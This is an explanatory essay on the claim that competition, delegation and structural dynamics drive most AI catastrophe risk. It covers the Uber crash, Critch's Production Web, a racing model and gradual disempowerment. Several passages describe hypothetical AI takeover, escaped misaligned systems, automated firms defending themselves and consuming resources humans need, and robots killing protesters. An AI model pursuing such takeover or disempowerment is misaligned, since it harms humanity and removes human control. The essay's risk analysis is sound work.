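# The case that multipolar and structural dynamics account for most AI catastrophe risk

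## What the claim says

Some researchers hold that most of the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence comes from competition between firms and states, people handing decisions to machines, and large numbers of AI systems acting on one another. Many others focus on a single AI system that pursues goals its developers never intended, or one person who uses AI to build a weapon.

Proponents of this claim usually have in mind an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets out an argument in which permanent human disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

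### Misuse, accidents and structure

By the late 2010s most discussions of AI risk sorted it into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as faking a video of a politician or fitting a bomb to a drone that can recognise its target. Accidents happen when AI systems behave in ways nobody intended, and the standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road. This scheme counts misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user wants, as an accident risk. Researchers discussed reducing misuse by reviewing AI papers before publication and keeping powerful tools away from dangerous people. To reduce accidents, engineers tried to make systems interpretable, so that people can see roughly why a system acts as it does, and robust, so that an unfamiliar situation does not make it fail disastrously.

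In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division leaves out many causes of harm. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They argued that analysts of both misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes, which is either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then neglects the earlier steps and relies on ethical guidelines, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology and punishment for offenders. A technology can also do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. On one disputed account, for example, the timetables of Europe's railways helped to bring on the First World War.

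So they proposed adding a structural perspective. By structure they mean the environment in which people make decisions and the incentives they face, and they trace influence in both directions between structure and AI.

AI can change the structure by making attack easier than defence, or by making an industry look winner-take-all. Competent and well-meaning people then come under pressure to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Many analysts worry, for example, that AI will help attackers more than defenders in cyber operations. Each state would then have more reason to break into its rivals' networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned and nobody wanted a conflict. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence and, outside security, to the replacement of workers, the erosion of privacy and monopoly (if AI brings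 increasing returns to scale, big companies gain most).

The structure can also change AI by affecting how carefully people build systems and how soon they deploy them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who knew the risk of accidents and thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in a later interview with 80,000 Hours that this happens generally, because once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Legislatures and courts can bind all competitors within a country to the same rule, but no comparable authority governs states.

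Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accident risks by imagining a change in one agent's behaviour. Stopping a malicious user or making an engineer more patient would considerably reduce a misuse or accident risk. A structural risk would stay about the same, because someone else in the same position would do much the same thing. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set off the slide. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, explain that many different people might trigger the avalanche, so anyone trying to prevent it by working on individuals would have to stop them all.

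### The Uber crash of 2018

The main example in the 2019 essay is a road accident. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's self-driving unit was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Two months later, Fortune (2018) reported federal investigators' preliminary findings that the sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that Uber had disabled the automatic braking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute the accident to the pressures behind that decision. They say engineers switched off the emergency brake because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More or better engineers might have helped,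 but those pressures would have remained.

The evidence for the pressure came largely from insiders. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees and read internal emails. It reported that the unit was well behind its rivals and that its leaders were planning a demonstration ride for the chief executive. One internal document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big public demonstration. Two days after it circulated, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own. They said a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if other drivers were not paying attention, and that the human operator was there to deal with emergencies. It is hard to tell from this whether competition or caution influenced them more.

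The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its investigation nine months after the essay appeared, and its findings complicate the story. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking shut down whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons, saying that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not rank competing commands. Uber's own software delayed any emergency manoeuvre by one second because Uber worried about false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software did not brake hard at all. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors, and found that with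 its own braking system active, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

But the vision system had failed too. The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

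Taken as a single event, the crash does not pass the one-agent test. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least soften the impact, so a change in one person's behaviour might have saved her. The result changes for the general risk of such crashes, because another operator in the same seat would have faced the same temptation to stop watching the road. The NTSB regards long lapses of attention as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber seldom checked its in-car footage, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

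The answer changes again at the level of the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant. But an organisation is also an agent, and a more careful Uber could have prevented this death by itself. Blaming the market as a whole would require showing that any firm in Uber's position would have neglected safety in the same way, which an inquiry into one firm cannot do. The result of the test depends on what we count as one agent and on whether we are explaining an event or a level of risk.

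### Multipolar and structural

A takeover happens when one AI system, or several acting together, takes control from humans against their will. A multipolar scenario is a future in which several powerful states, firms or AI systems coexist and none controls the rest. A future with a single dominant power is unipolar.

Writers often use "multipolar" and "structural" together, but "multipolar" describes how many powers there are, while "structural" describes where the risk comes from. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI would have no rival to fear, but it could still face structural pressure. Its investors could press for an early release, and its divisions could compete for budget by automating faster than one another. The engineers at Uber felt some of this internal pressure alongside market pressure. Now suppose that a single laboratory, under no pressure to hurry, makes a mistake in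 training, and several of its systems escape, each with its own goals. That world may well be multipolar, since no system commands the others, but the cause was not structural, because a more careful engineer would have prevented the escape.

The ideas overlap because rivalry between several powers is an obvious source of structural pressure. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch is sure that a single all-powerful agent could cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. But he thinks this outcome is more likely with many competitors, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest.

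### Three readings of "most"

The claim that these dynamics "account for most of the risk" can mean at least three things, and people who make it do not always say which.

On a no-culprit reading, the claim is that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would more likely than not involve no misaligned system and no malicious user. Every AI system would do what its owner wants, and the catastrophe would happen without anyone intending it.

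On the competition reading, most AI catastrophes would not happen without competitive pressure. A catastrophe can count even if a misaligned system does all the damage, as long as the developers would have found the fault or waited if they had not been racing. Because this claim is counterfactual, a probability table of who was involved in which catastrophe will not settle it. To assess it, we need to describe the world without the race, which might have its own dangers, such as a single power that nobody can check.

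On the remedy reading, most catastrophes are best prevented by changing the structure, through treaties, liability law or shared safety standards. Whether this is true depends on what people can change. If competition contributed to nearly every catastrophe but also made treaties impossible, technical work would be the better use of effort. Conversely, a rule that slows everyone down may give engineers time to find a technical fault that competition did not cause.

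An invented set of ten possible catastrophes shows how far the readings differ. In six, a firm racing a rival releases a misaligned system, which takes over. In the seventh, a system takes over because of a fault that nobody was under pressure to overlook. In the eighth, a terrorist uses AI to make a virus. In the last two, competing firms and governments automate until people can no longer support themselves, although every system obeys its owner. The competition reading is true of eight of the ten cases, and the no-culprit reading of only two. The example doesn't settle the remedy reading, because it doesn't specify whether anyone could have restrained the race.

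The no-culprit reading is by far the strongest of these claims. It excludes every catastrophe in which a misaligned system or a malicious user played a part, no matter how much competition contributed. That excludes a lot, since a race between developers is one of the more likely reasons someone would release a misaligned system.

Evidence for one reading of the claim is often used to support another. The Uber crash supports the competition reading at most. It involved faulty software and a distracted operator, so it is not evidence for a catastrophe in which every part worked. Differing definitions can make this switch between readings hard to notice. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss stories in which competent, well-intentioned people hand control to AI systems bit by bit because they must stay competitive. They class these as neither misuse nor accident because nobody in them is malicious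 or incompetent. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accidents by whether the AI behaves in unintended ways, and by that definition these stories are accidents, because they involve alignment failure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe put no figure on the structural share of the risk. They asked analysts to add a structural perspective to their existing ones. They also endorsed a conditional version of the remedy reading, writing that where structure encourages risky action, changing it in a coordinated way is "often the most, and sometimes the only, effective policy direction." In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe observed that many analyses of AI risk, including most of those concerned with superintelligence, still focused mainly on misuse and accidents. He may well have been right, but structural causes could be neglected and still account for little of the risk. Clarke and Whittlestone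 doubt that a "structural proportion" of the risk is well defined if structure is only a way of looking at risks.

### Who holds what

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) associates Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Joseph Carlsmith and Toby Ord, among others, with sudden takeover. The essay also criticizes the gradual alternatives, questioning their shared assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes AI systems that slowly weaken economic and political institutions until collapse becomes more likely. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society step by step, without any openly hostile AI. Other scholars stress interactions among many AI systems, which the 2023 review of misaligned power-seeking mentions in a footnote as a third pathway beside misalignment and misuse. Critch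 puts economic competition at the center of scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single human or machine being the cause.

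## The argument from economic competition

Critch works at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. He made his case in 2021 with a story he called the Production Web, which he told several times, changing who does what in each version.

### The Production Web

The first version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several technology companies use it to build competing "management assistants", programs that analyze a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find they can let the software direct their staff. Firms that leave these decisions to people begin to fall behind.

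The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they form a small economy spanning materials, real estate, construction and utilities. Precision manufacturers join them and can build almost anything given raw materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can keep operating without any outside input, which makes them a "web". One firm writes an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years most of the web's employees have left with generous retirement packages.

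At first people benefit, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. The courts are little help, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of goods at low prices. Each company aims, roughly, to maximise production in its sector, but its exact objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that someone once tuned to give good business results. By the time everyone agrees that these objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

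Critch labels this version 1a. In 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers automate their jobs before managers automate theirs, and the software that decides what to build arrives later. In 1c, institutions resist more. Some banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Then some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax theirs too, or lose importance. People ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war. In 1d, everything happens faster. Automated trading organisations win the public over with free houses within a year, and in the second year they start covering the Earth with factories.

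All four versions end with the same sentence about the loss of resources that humans need. Critch wrote all four endings, so their agreement is not evidence that real economies would converge in this way. The retellings do show that he thinks the outcome doesn't depend on which profession is automated first, whether banks adapt, or how hard regulators try, as long as the regulators eventually fall behind.

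### Competition as a control loop

Critch calls the pattern behind these stories a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), meaning a process that reaches the same outcome whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different moments without changing the destination. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone. Critch suspects that some routes to extinction are similar, in that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not be enough to stop them, and might be harder than changing the structure around it.

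A process this robust probably has a control loop that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does when a room cools. In the Production Web, competitive pressure is that loop. A firm that keeps its human managers is slower and more expensive, so it loses business to firms that replace them, and the economy becomes more automated. Countries with strict rules similarly lose companies to countries with laxer ones. Each change that speeds up production spreads no matter who makes it first, so the order of events can vary.

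This argument assumes that efficient changes spread. One reviewer, who thought highly of the essay, objected that in Critch's scenarios much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against them. The reviewer expected more work on the scenarios to resolve most of these problems. A second reviewer, whose view resembled comments by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought the essay was a distraction because the biggest problems come from AI systems acting as agents.

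Competition doesn't always push standards down. Critch himself cites policy research that found historical races to the top and to the middle, and he endorses a proposal to have regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI. Competition favours whatever wins customers, money or territory. If buyers or the law punished firms for cutting people out, the same pressure would benefit people.

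### A model of a race

Critch counts companies that race to the bottom on safety as another RAAP. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) had already presented a mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad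 as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

The next step is to find the model's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/µ. But the cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

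With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives s = 1/2, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If both teams chose total safety, each would expect a payoff of 1/2. At equilibrium each expects only 1/4, because it wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those wins. Agreeing to be safe isn't enough, because starting from total safety, a team that cuts safety by ε gains ε in expected winnings and loses only ε/2 in added risk.

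Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
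| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a greater role for skill. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first among five than between two.

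In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team bases its safety level on the size of its lead, so a close race is more dangerous. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to total ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If so, the model implies that races become more dangerous as the field matures and teams learn where they stand.

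The paper acknowledges several simplifications. All teams feel the same enmity, information is all or nothing, and the teams go straight to equilibrium instead of adjusting to one another over time. In *AI Arms Race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers proposed adding a government regulator and suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a product work at all. The second suggestion challenges the model's central assumption that every precaution slows a team down. The model also leaves out the public, which would suffer the disaster without having entered the race.

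This model supports the competition reading of the claim, because a team without rivals would have no reason to cut corners. It does not support the no-culprit reading, because the catastrophe always comes from the winner's own unsafe AI. Unlike the race in this model, competition in the Production Web has no end point, so pressure on its companies would continue after the first powerful systems had turned out to be safe.

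### From Moloch to the production web

The general idea is older than Critch's story. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described competitions in which anyone who sacrifices some other value for an advantage prospers, and anyone who refuses dies out. Eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. Alexander used the name Moloch for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it.

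*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when niceness would have a chance even if they were 95% selfish. This is a fair point about people, but Critch's argument depends less on motives than on who stays in business. A kind owner who keeps human staff still has higher costs. Kindness would change the outcome only if enough customers paid extra for it or enough voters required it.

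Alexander applied the idea to automation in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a company making batteries for electric cars that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business. Each replacement is a sensible way to pursue profit. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies, in an economy that keeps growing without serving anyone.

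Alexander doubted that this could happen on a large scale. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people, so every supply chain should end with a human customer. Ownership should work the same way, with humans as "stockholders of last resort". A mining-robot company and a steel company could trade only with each other forever, but he saw no reason why anyone would pay to set up such a loop, so it would have to form by accident. Goals might also drift. If each of a hundred layers of companies slightly misreads the wishes of the next, the last layer could be doing something no human wants. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would arrive before anyone had built an economy around it.

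Critch and David Krueger brought the idea into AI safety research with *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Their list of risks includes human enfeeblement and the economic displacement of humans, and Critch later described economic displacement as a slippery slope from unemployment to extinction. They also organised research by how many people delegate to how many AI systems, from one person instructing one system to many people instructing many systems.

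Three years later, Critch retold the Production Web in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), written with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. *TASRA* sorts the harms of AI by whether one group built the technology and whether that group expected or wanted the harm. The Production Web illustrates the first type, diffusion of responsibility, in which nobody in particular is mainly responsible. In its account, AI spreads while it still helps its users. Competition then makes institutions hand over control to AI, both to work faster and to deal with partners that are equally fast. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop. Once the automated companies supply one another, neither production nor sales gives them a reason to protect people.

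Their companies now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status rather than simply maximising production. The software learned these goals by imitating human executives. The ending is also more open. At best, people shut the web down and endure decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. At worst, they fight the companies or die before they can organise.

To make a closed loop seem less strange, Critch and Russell compare it to algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poison other creatures as a side effect, and to colonies that became independent enough to revolt against their founding countries. An algal bloom never had customers to depend on, so the colonies, which did depend on someone else at first, are the closer comparison. But the colonists already wanted things for themselves, while the companies in the Production Web have to acquire their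 own aims along the way.

### Industrial dehumanization

Alexander asked why anyone would pay for an economy that serves nobody. Critch's answer, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), is that some people wouldn't mind.

Critch now called the process industrial dehumanization, the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy that no longer needs or serves humans. The "machine economy" consists of the industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The "human economy" consists of industries that serve people and not machines, such as health care, agriculture, education and entertainment. Critch expects the machine economy to flourish and the human economy to wither after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human work. He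 thinks this is more likely to kill everyone than an early loss of control over AGI, and he started a healthcare company partly to resist it.

He predicts that 1 to 10% of people will willingly tolerate the change and gain power from it, until they too die and machines replace them. He calls their attitude successionism. Some of them believe humanity deserves to die out, or regard AI systems as its children. Others think a transhuman future is worth the sacrifice, or would accept death for the sake of an artificial lover. He also includes people who care only about their own tribe, and people fixated on short-term goals, whom he compares to oil executives who ignore global warming.

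Critch bases the figure on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to think that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. This is weak evidence for a claim about humanity as a whole, because developers are an unusual group and people can say such things to a colleague without ever acting on them. But developers have far more influence over AI than most people, so a small minority of them could matter more than a large minority of the public.

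The definition of successionists is also loose. Critch defines them as people who foresee that machines will cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accept it, but someone fixated on next year's profits may not foresee this. If such people count as successionists, the 1 to 10% estimate looks low. Otherwise, the argument depends on competition giving a committed minority that knows what it is doing enough power to outweigh everyone else.

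This differs from the 2021 story, in which nobody had to want or accept the outcome. The companies in the Production Web also have objectives that conflict with human survival, whereas AI systems in an industrial dehumanization could obey their owners perfectly. Critch concludes that research on making AI obedient will not help with this part of the problem.

A later story relies less on willing humans. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine humanoid robots that become popular as friends and win legal rights in more and more countries. The robots then take over nearly all work, earn their own money and become the world's main producers and consumers. In many regions it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food. People protest, but they have few votes and little money, and most of them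 starve. The paper classes this outcome as unintentional, although machines in the story also kill violent protesters "as pests". Legal personhood is important in this version because robots with their own incomes can supply the demand that Alexander thought could only come from humans.

### Economic models of full automation

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy in which machines can replace people in both physical and mental work. Under full automation, long-run growth becomes proportional to the growth of computing power and robots. If some tasks still need humans, growth continues to depend on making those people more productive. In theory, then, an economy could grow without human workers, but only once every essential task is automated. Growth could accelerate before that point. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports models in which annual growth could exceed 20% once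 AI can do 30 to 40% of economically valuable tasks, with most of the gains perhaps going to owners of capital.

The effect on wages depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), wages fall to zero, but only because the model removes human labour from the production function, so the result restates the premise. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) is more informative. In its benchmark case, labour income near full automation is proportional to the shrinking margin of tasks that still need people, multiplied by a term for how productive the economy around those tasks is. If the margin halves every year, labour income falls by a quarter annually when the productivity term grows by 50% a year, and holds steady when that term doubles every year.

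*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the idea of a bottleneck to examine when human work would last. A bottleneck is a task that must either expand without limit or become ever more valuable at the margin if output is to grow without limit. If computing power is finite, human work can survive because some tasks are very expensive to automate. If computing power grows for ever, human work lasts only if at least one essential physical task has an infinite automation cost. The Production Web depends on mining, construction and freight, so it would be most likely to stall there. A shortage of good robots might delay it for years, but people would remain necessary only if the limit on automation were permanent.

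*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) is the closest match to Critch's claim about competition. In its model, a firm that replaces its workers keeps the savings, but the workers then have less to spend, and most of that loss falls on other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for firms as a group, and both workers and owners end up worse off. A voluntary agreement to limit layoffs doesn't hold, because automating is profitable for each firm whatever the others do. Retraining and income support don't slow automation either, and only a tax on automation changes the incentive. This happens without any AI system misbehaving, so the paper illustrates the no-culprit reading, though for a harm far short of extinction.

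*The AI Layoff Trap* also differs from Critch's story in that owners suffer because their customers are people who have lost their wages. In Critch's machine economy, the customers are other automated companies, so falling human demand would no longer hurt profits. As companies came to sell to each other instead of to people, the losses that might persuade owners to accept a tax would fade.

Even a wage of zero would not end human control. People who own the machines could live on profits, and governments could distribute them. Critch's conclusion also requires ownership to stop mattering. In the 2021 story this happens because boards no longer understand the companies they direct, and in Critch and Tsimerman's story because robots own themselves in much of the world. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a third possibility, in which people keep some income but AI systems outbid them for land,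 energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grows richer. Whether that happens depends on how large a share of the wealth humans still hold, and can't be determined from wage models alone.

All of this could happen before robots were everywhere. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes growth in which ordinary factories build androids from growth in which androids reproduce themselves. In its model, production can become autonomous while androids are still a small minority, although the model leaves out the energy they would need. Androids can also equal humans in number without being able to sustain their own production, so the number of androids would be a poor guide to whether production had become autonomous.

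## The argument from society's falling dependence on people

In Critch's Production Web, companies escape human control first and the rest of society follows. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, argues that culture and government could escape human control in a similar way. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper later that year.

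The argument's premise is that institutions serve people partly because they can't run without them. People exercise some control deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence that nobody planned. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated even if it never holds an election, and an employer short of staff has a reason to treat them well. Both reasons disappear if AI does the work.

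The argument holds even if institutions serve people imperfectly today. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in its *Gradual Disempowerment* profile that institutions wage wars and cause pollution, but that people have become richer, longer-lived and more numerous under them. The worry is that institutions would come to serve people less well. This could happen without anyone seizing power, and even if the AI systems followed their instructions throughout.

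### The economy, culture and the state

Most households live on wages, and companies decide what to make based on what households buy. Earlier machines replaced people at only some tasks, so displaced workers could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could take over nearly every kind of mental work, including any new jobs that displaced workers might move into. Firms adopt it for the competitive reasons Critch gives. Firms may also stop training people well before AI can do their jobs, since recouping the cost of an education takes years. As wages shrink, households account for less of total spending, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Human managers lose control too. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that tries to overrule its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy.

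In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of a much larger economy shrinks and they no longer direct it. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs.

The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have needed people to create them and others to like them enough to pass them on. A belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them or make them lose ground to more productive neighbours. AI systems can already write and recommend content, and they could become companions and eventually an audience that passes ideas around without people. A group could then adopt an ideology that is terrible for its members without falling behind, because its machines would keep its economy productive.

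States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People in those roles can strike, work slowly or refuse to fire on a crowd, and dictators have to allow for this as much as elected leaders do. AI could supply the revenue, do the administrative work and eventually do the policing and fighting. Elections might go on as before while politicians relied on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. Officials could come to see human judgement as a delay or a security risk.

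### How one loss leads to another

Today people can often use one of these systems to correct another, as when voters elect a government that regulates a polluting industry. But the systems' influence on each other can also spread damage. Companies that earned most of their money without human workers or customers could still advertise and lobby, but they would have less reason to lobby for anything people need. They might obtain laws that let AIs own property, and AI-produced media might persuade voters that such laws were fair.

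In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and the discussion below it, Tom Davidson (2025) of the research group Forethought questioned this step. He asked why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another in good shape, given that they start that way. People who kept their wealth could pay for the culture they liked and influence the government. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the three could just as easily make one another worse. The co-author worried most about a version in which the winning idea is that people should hand as much power as possible to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could spread that idea before anyone had lost income.

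This argument relies on competition about as heavily as Critch's does, because feedback can make a loss grow but can't start one. It adds the claim that AI would make people dispensable in several areas of society at around the same time, leaving them without a strong position in any one area from which to repair the others.

### Permanent loss and sudden collapse

Kulveit and colleagues call the end state an existential catastrophe because they expect it to be permanent. To regain control, people would need money, public attention or state power, and by then they would have little of each. People could lose control without anyone dying. But if institutions have no reason to keep farmland or clean water for people, and people can't make them, humanity may not survive. Whether people would act before then is disputed separately.

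*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment more strictly. It represents people's effective influence as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and counts disempowerment as permanent only if the number is low and people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence for good. Dependence alone doesn't qualify, since a country can depend completely on its electricity grid and still decide how to run it. Choosing the number involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that some versions of the scenario could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management. It reserves the word "catastrophe" for a handover that people didn't intend and that few would endorse.

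Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, had distinguished gradual from sudden catastrophe a year earlier, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She uses the term decisive for the usual picture, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. She quotes Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad ..."

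Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller harms build up and interact, each weakening markets, democratic institutions or public trust a little. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, until civilisation collapses irreversibly. Specialists in AI ethics already study these harms, which include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, biased systems, mass surveillance and lost jobs. If she is right, those specialists and the people who worry about extinction have been working on parts of the same problem.

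Writers often group Kasirzadeh with Kulveit, but their scenarios end differently. Institutions become fragile and break in hers, whereas in his they may run better than ever while serving people less and less. A booming economy and an efficient civil service would therefore be evidence against her hypothesis but compatible with his. Her list of harms also includes deliberate attacks, so an accumulative catastrophe could easily have culprits, and it would then fall outside the no-culprit reading. She doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, so it is hard to tell whether any society is approaching one.

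*Why do we need social singularity?* questions the assumption, in both accounts, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Kulveit's account depends on this assumption more, because it requires people to become dispensable almost everywhere, whereas systems not much better than today's might do the damage Kasirzadeh describes. That damage could even stop the process Kulveit describes, since a society whose markets and government were failing would struggle to build data centres.

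### Oil states and pensioners

No country has stopped needing its people, but some governments rely much less than others on taxing them. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a natural resource, usually oil. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats such states as a partial precedent, as do Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about a similar fear. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process), applies the precedent to public finance. It argues that a government that taxed AI instead of workers would lose its incentive to look after citizens, so legislators should pass the token tax while that incentive still exists.

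Saudi Arabia fits part of this argument. Its citizens pay no personal income tax and have never elected a national legislature. But they receive free schooling and health care, and many have government jobs. A government that barely needs its citizens' labour can evidently support them while ignoring their opinions, which suggests that people might lose political influence well before they lose income.

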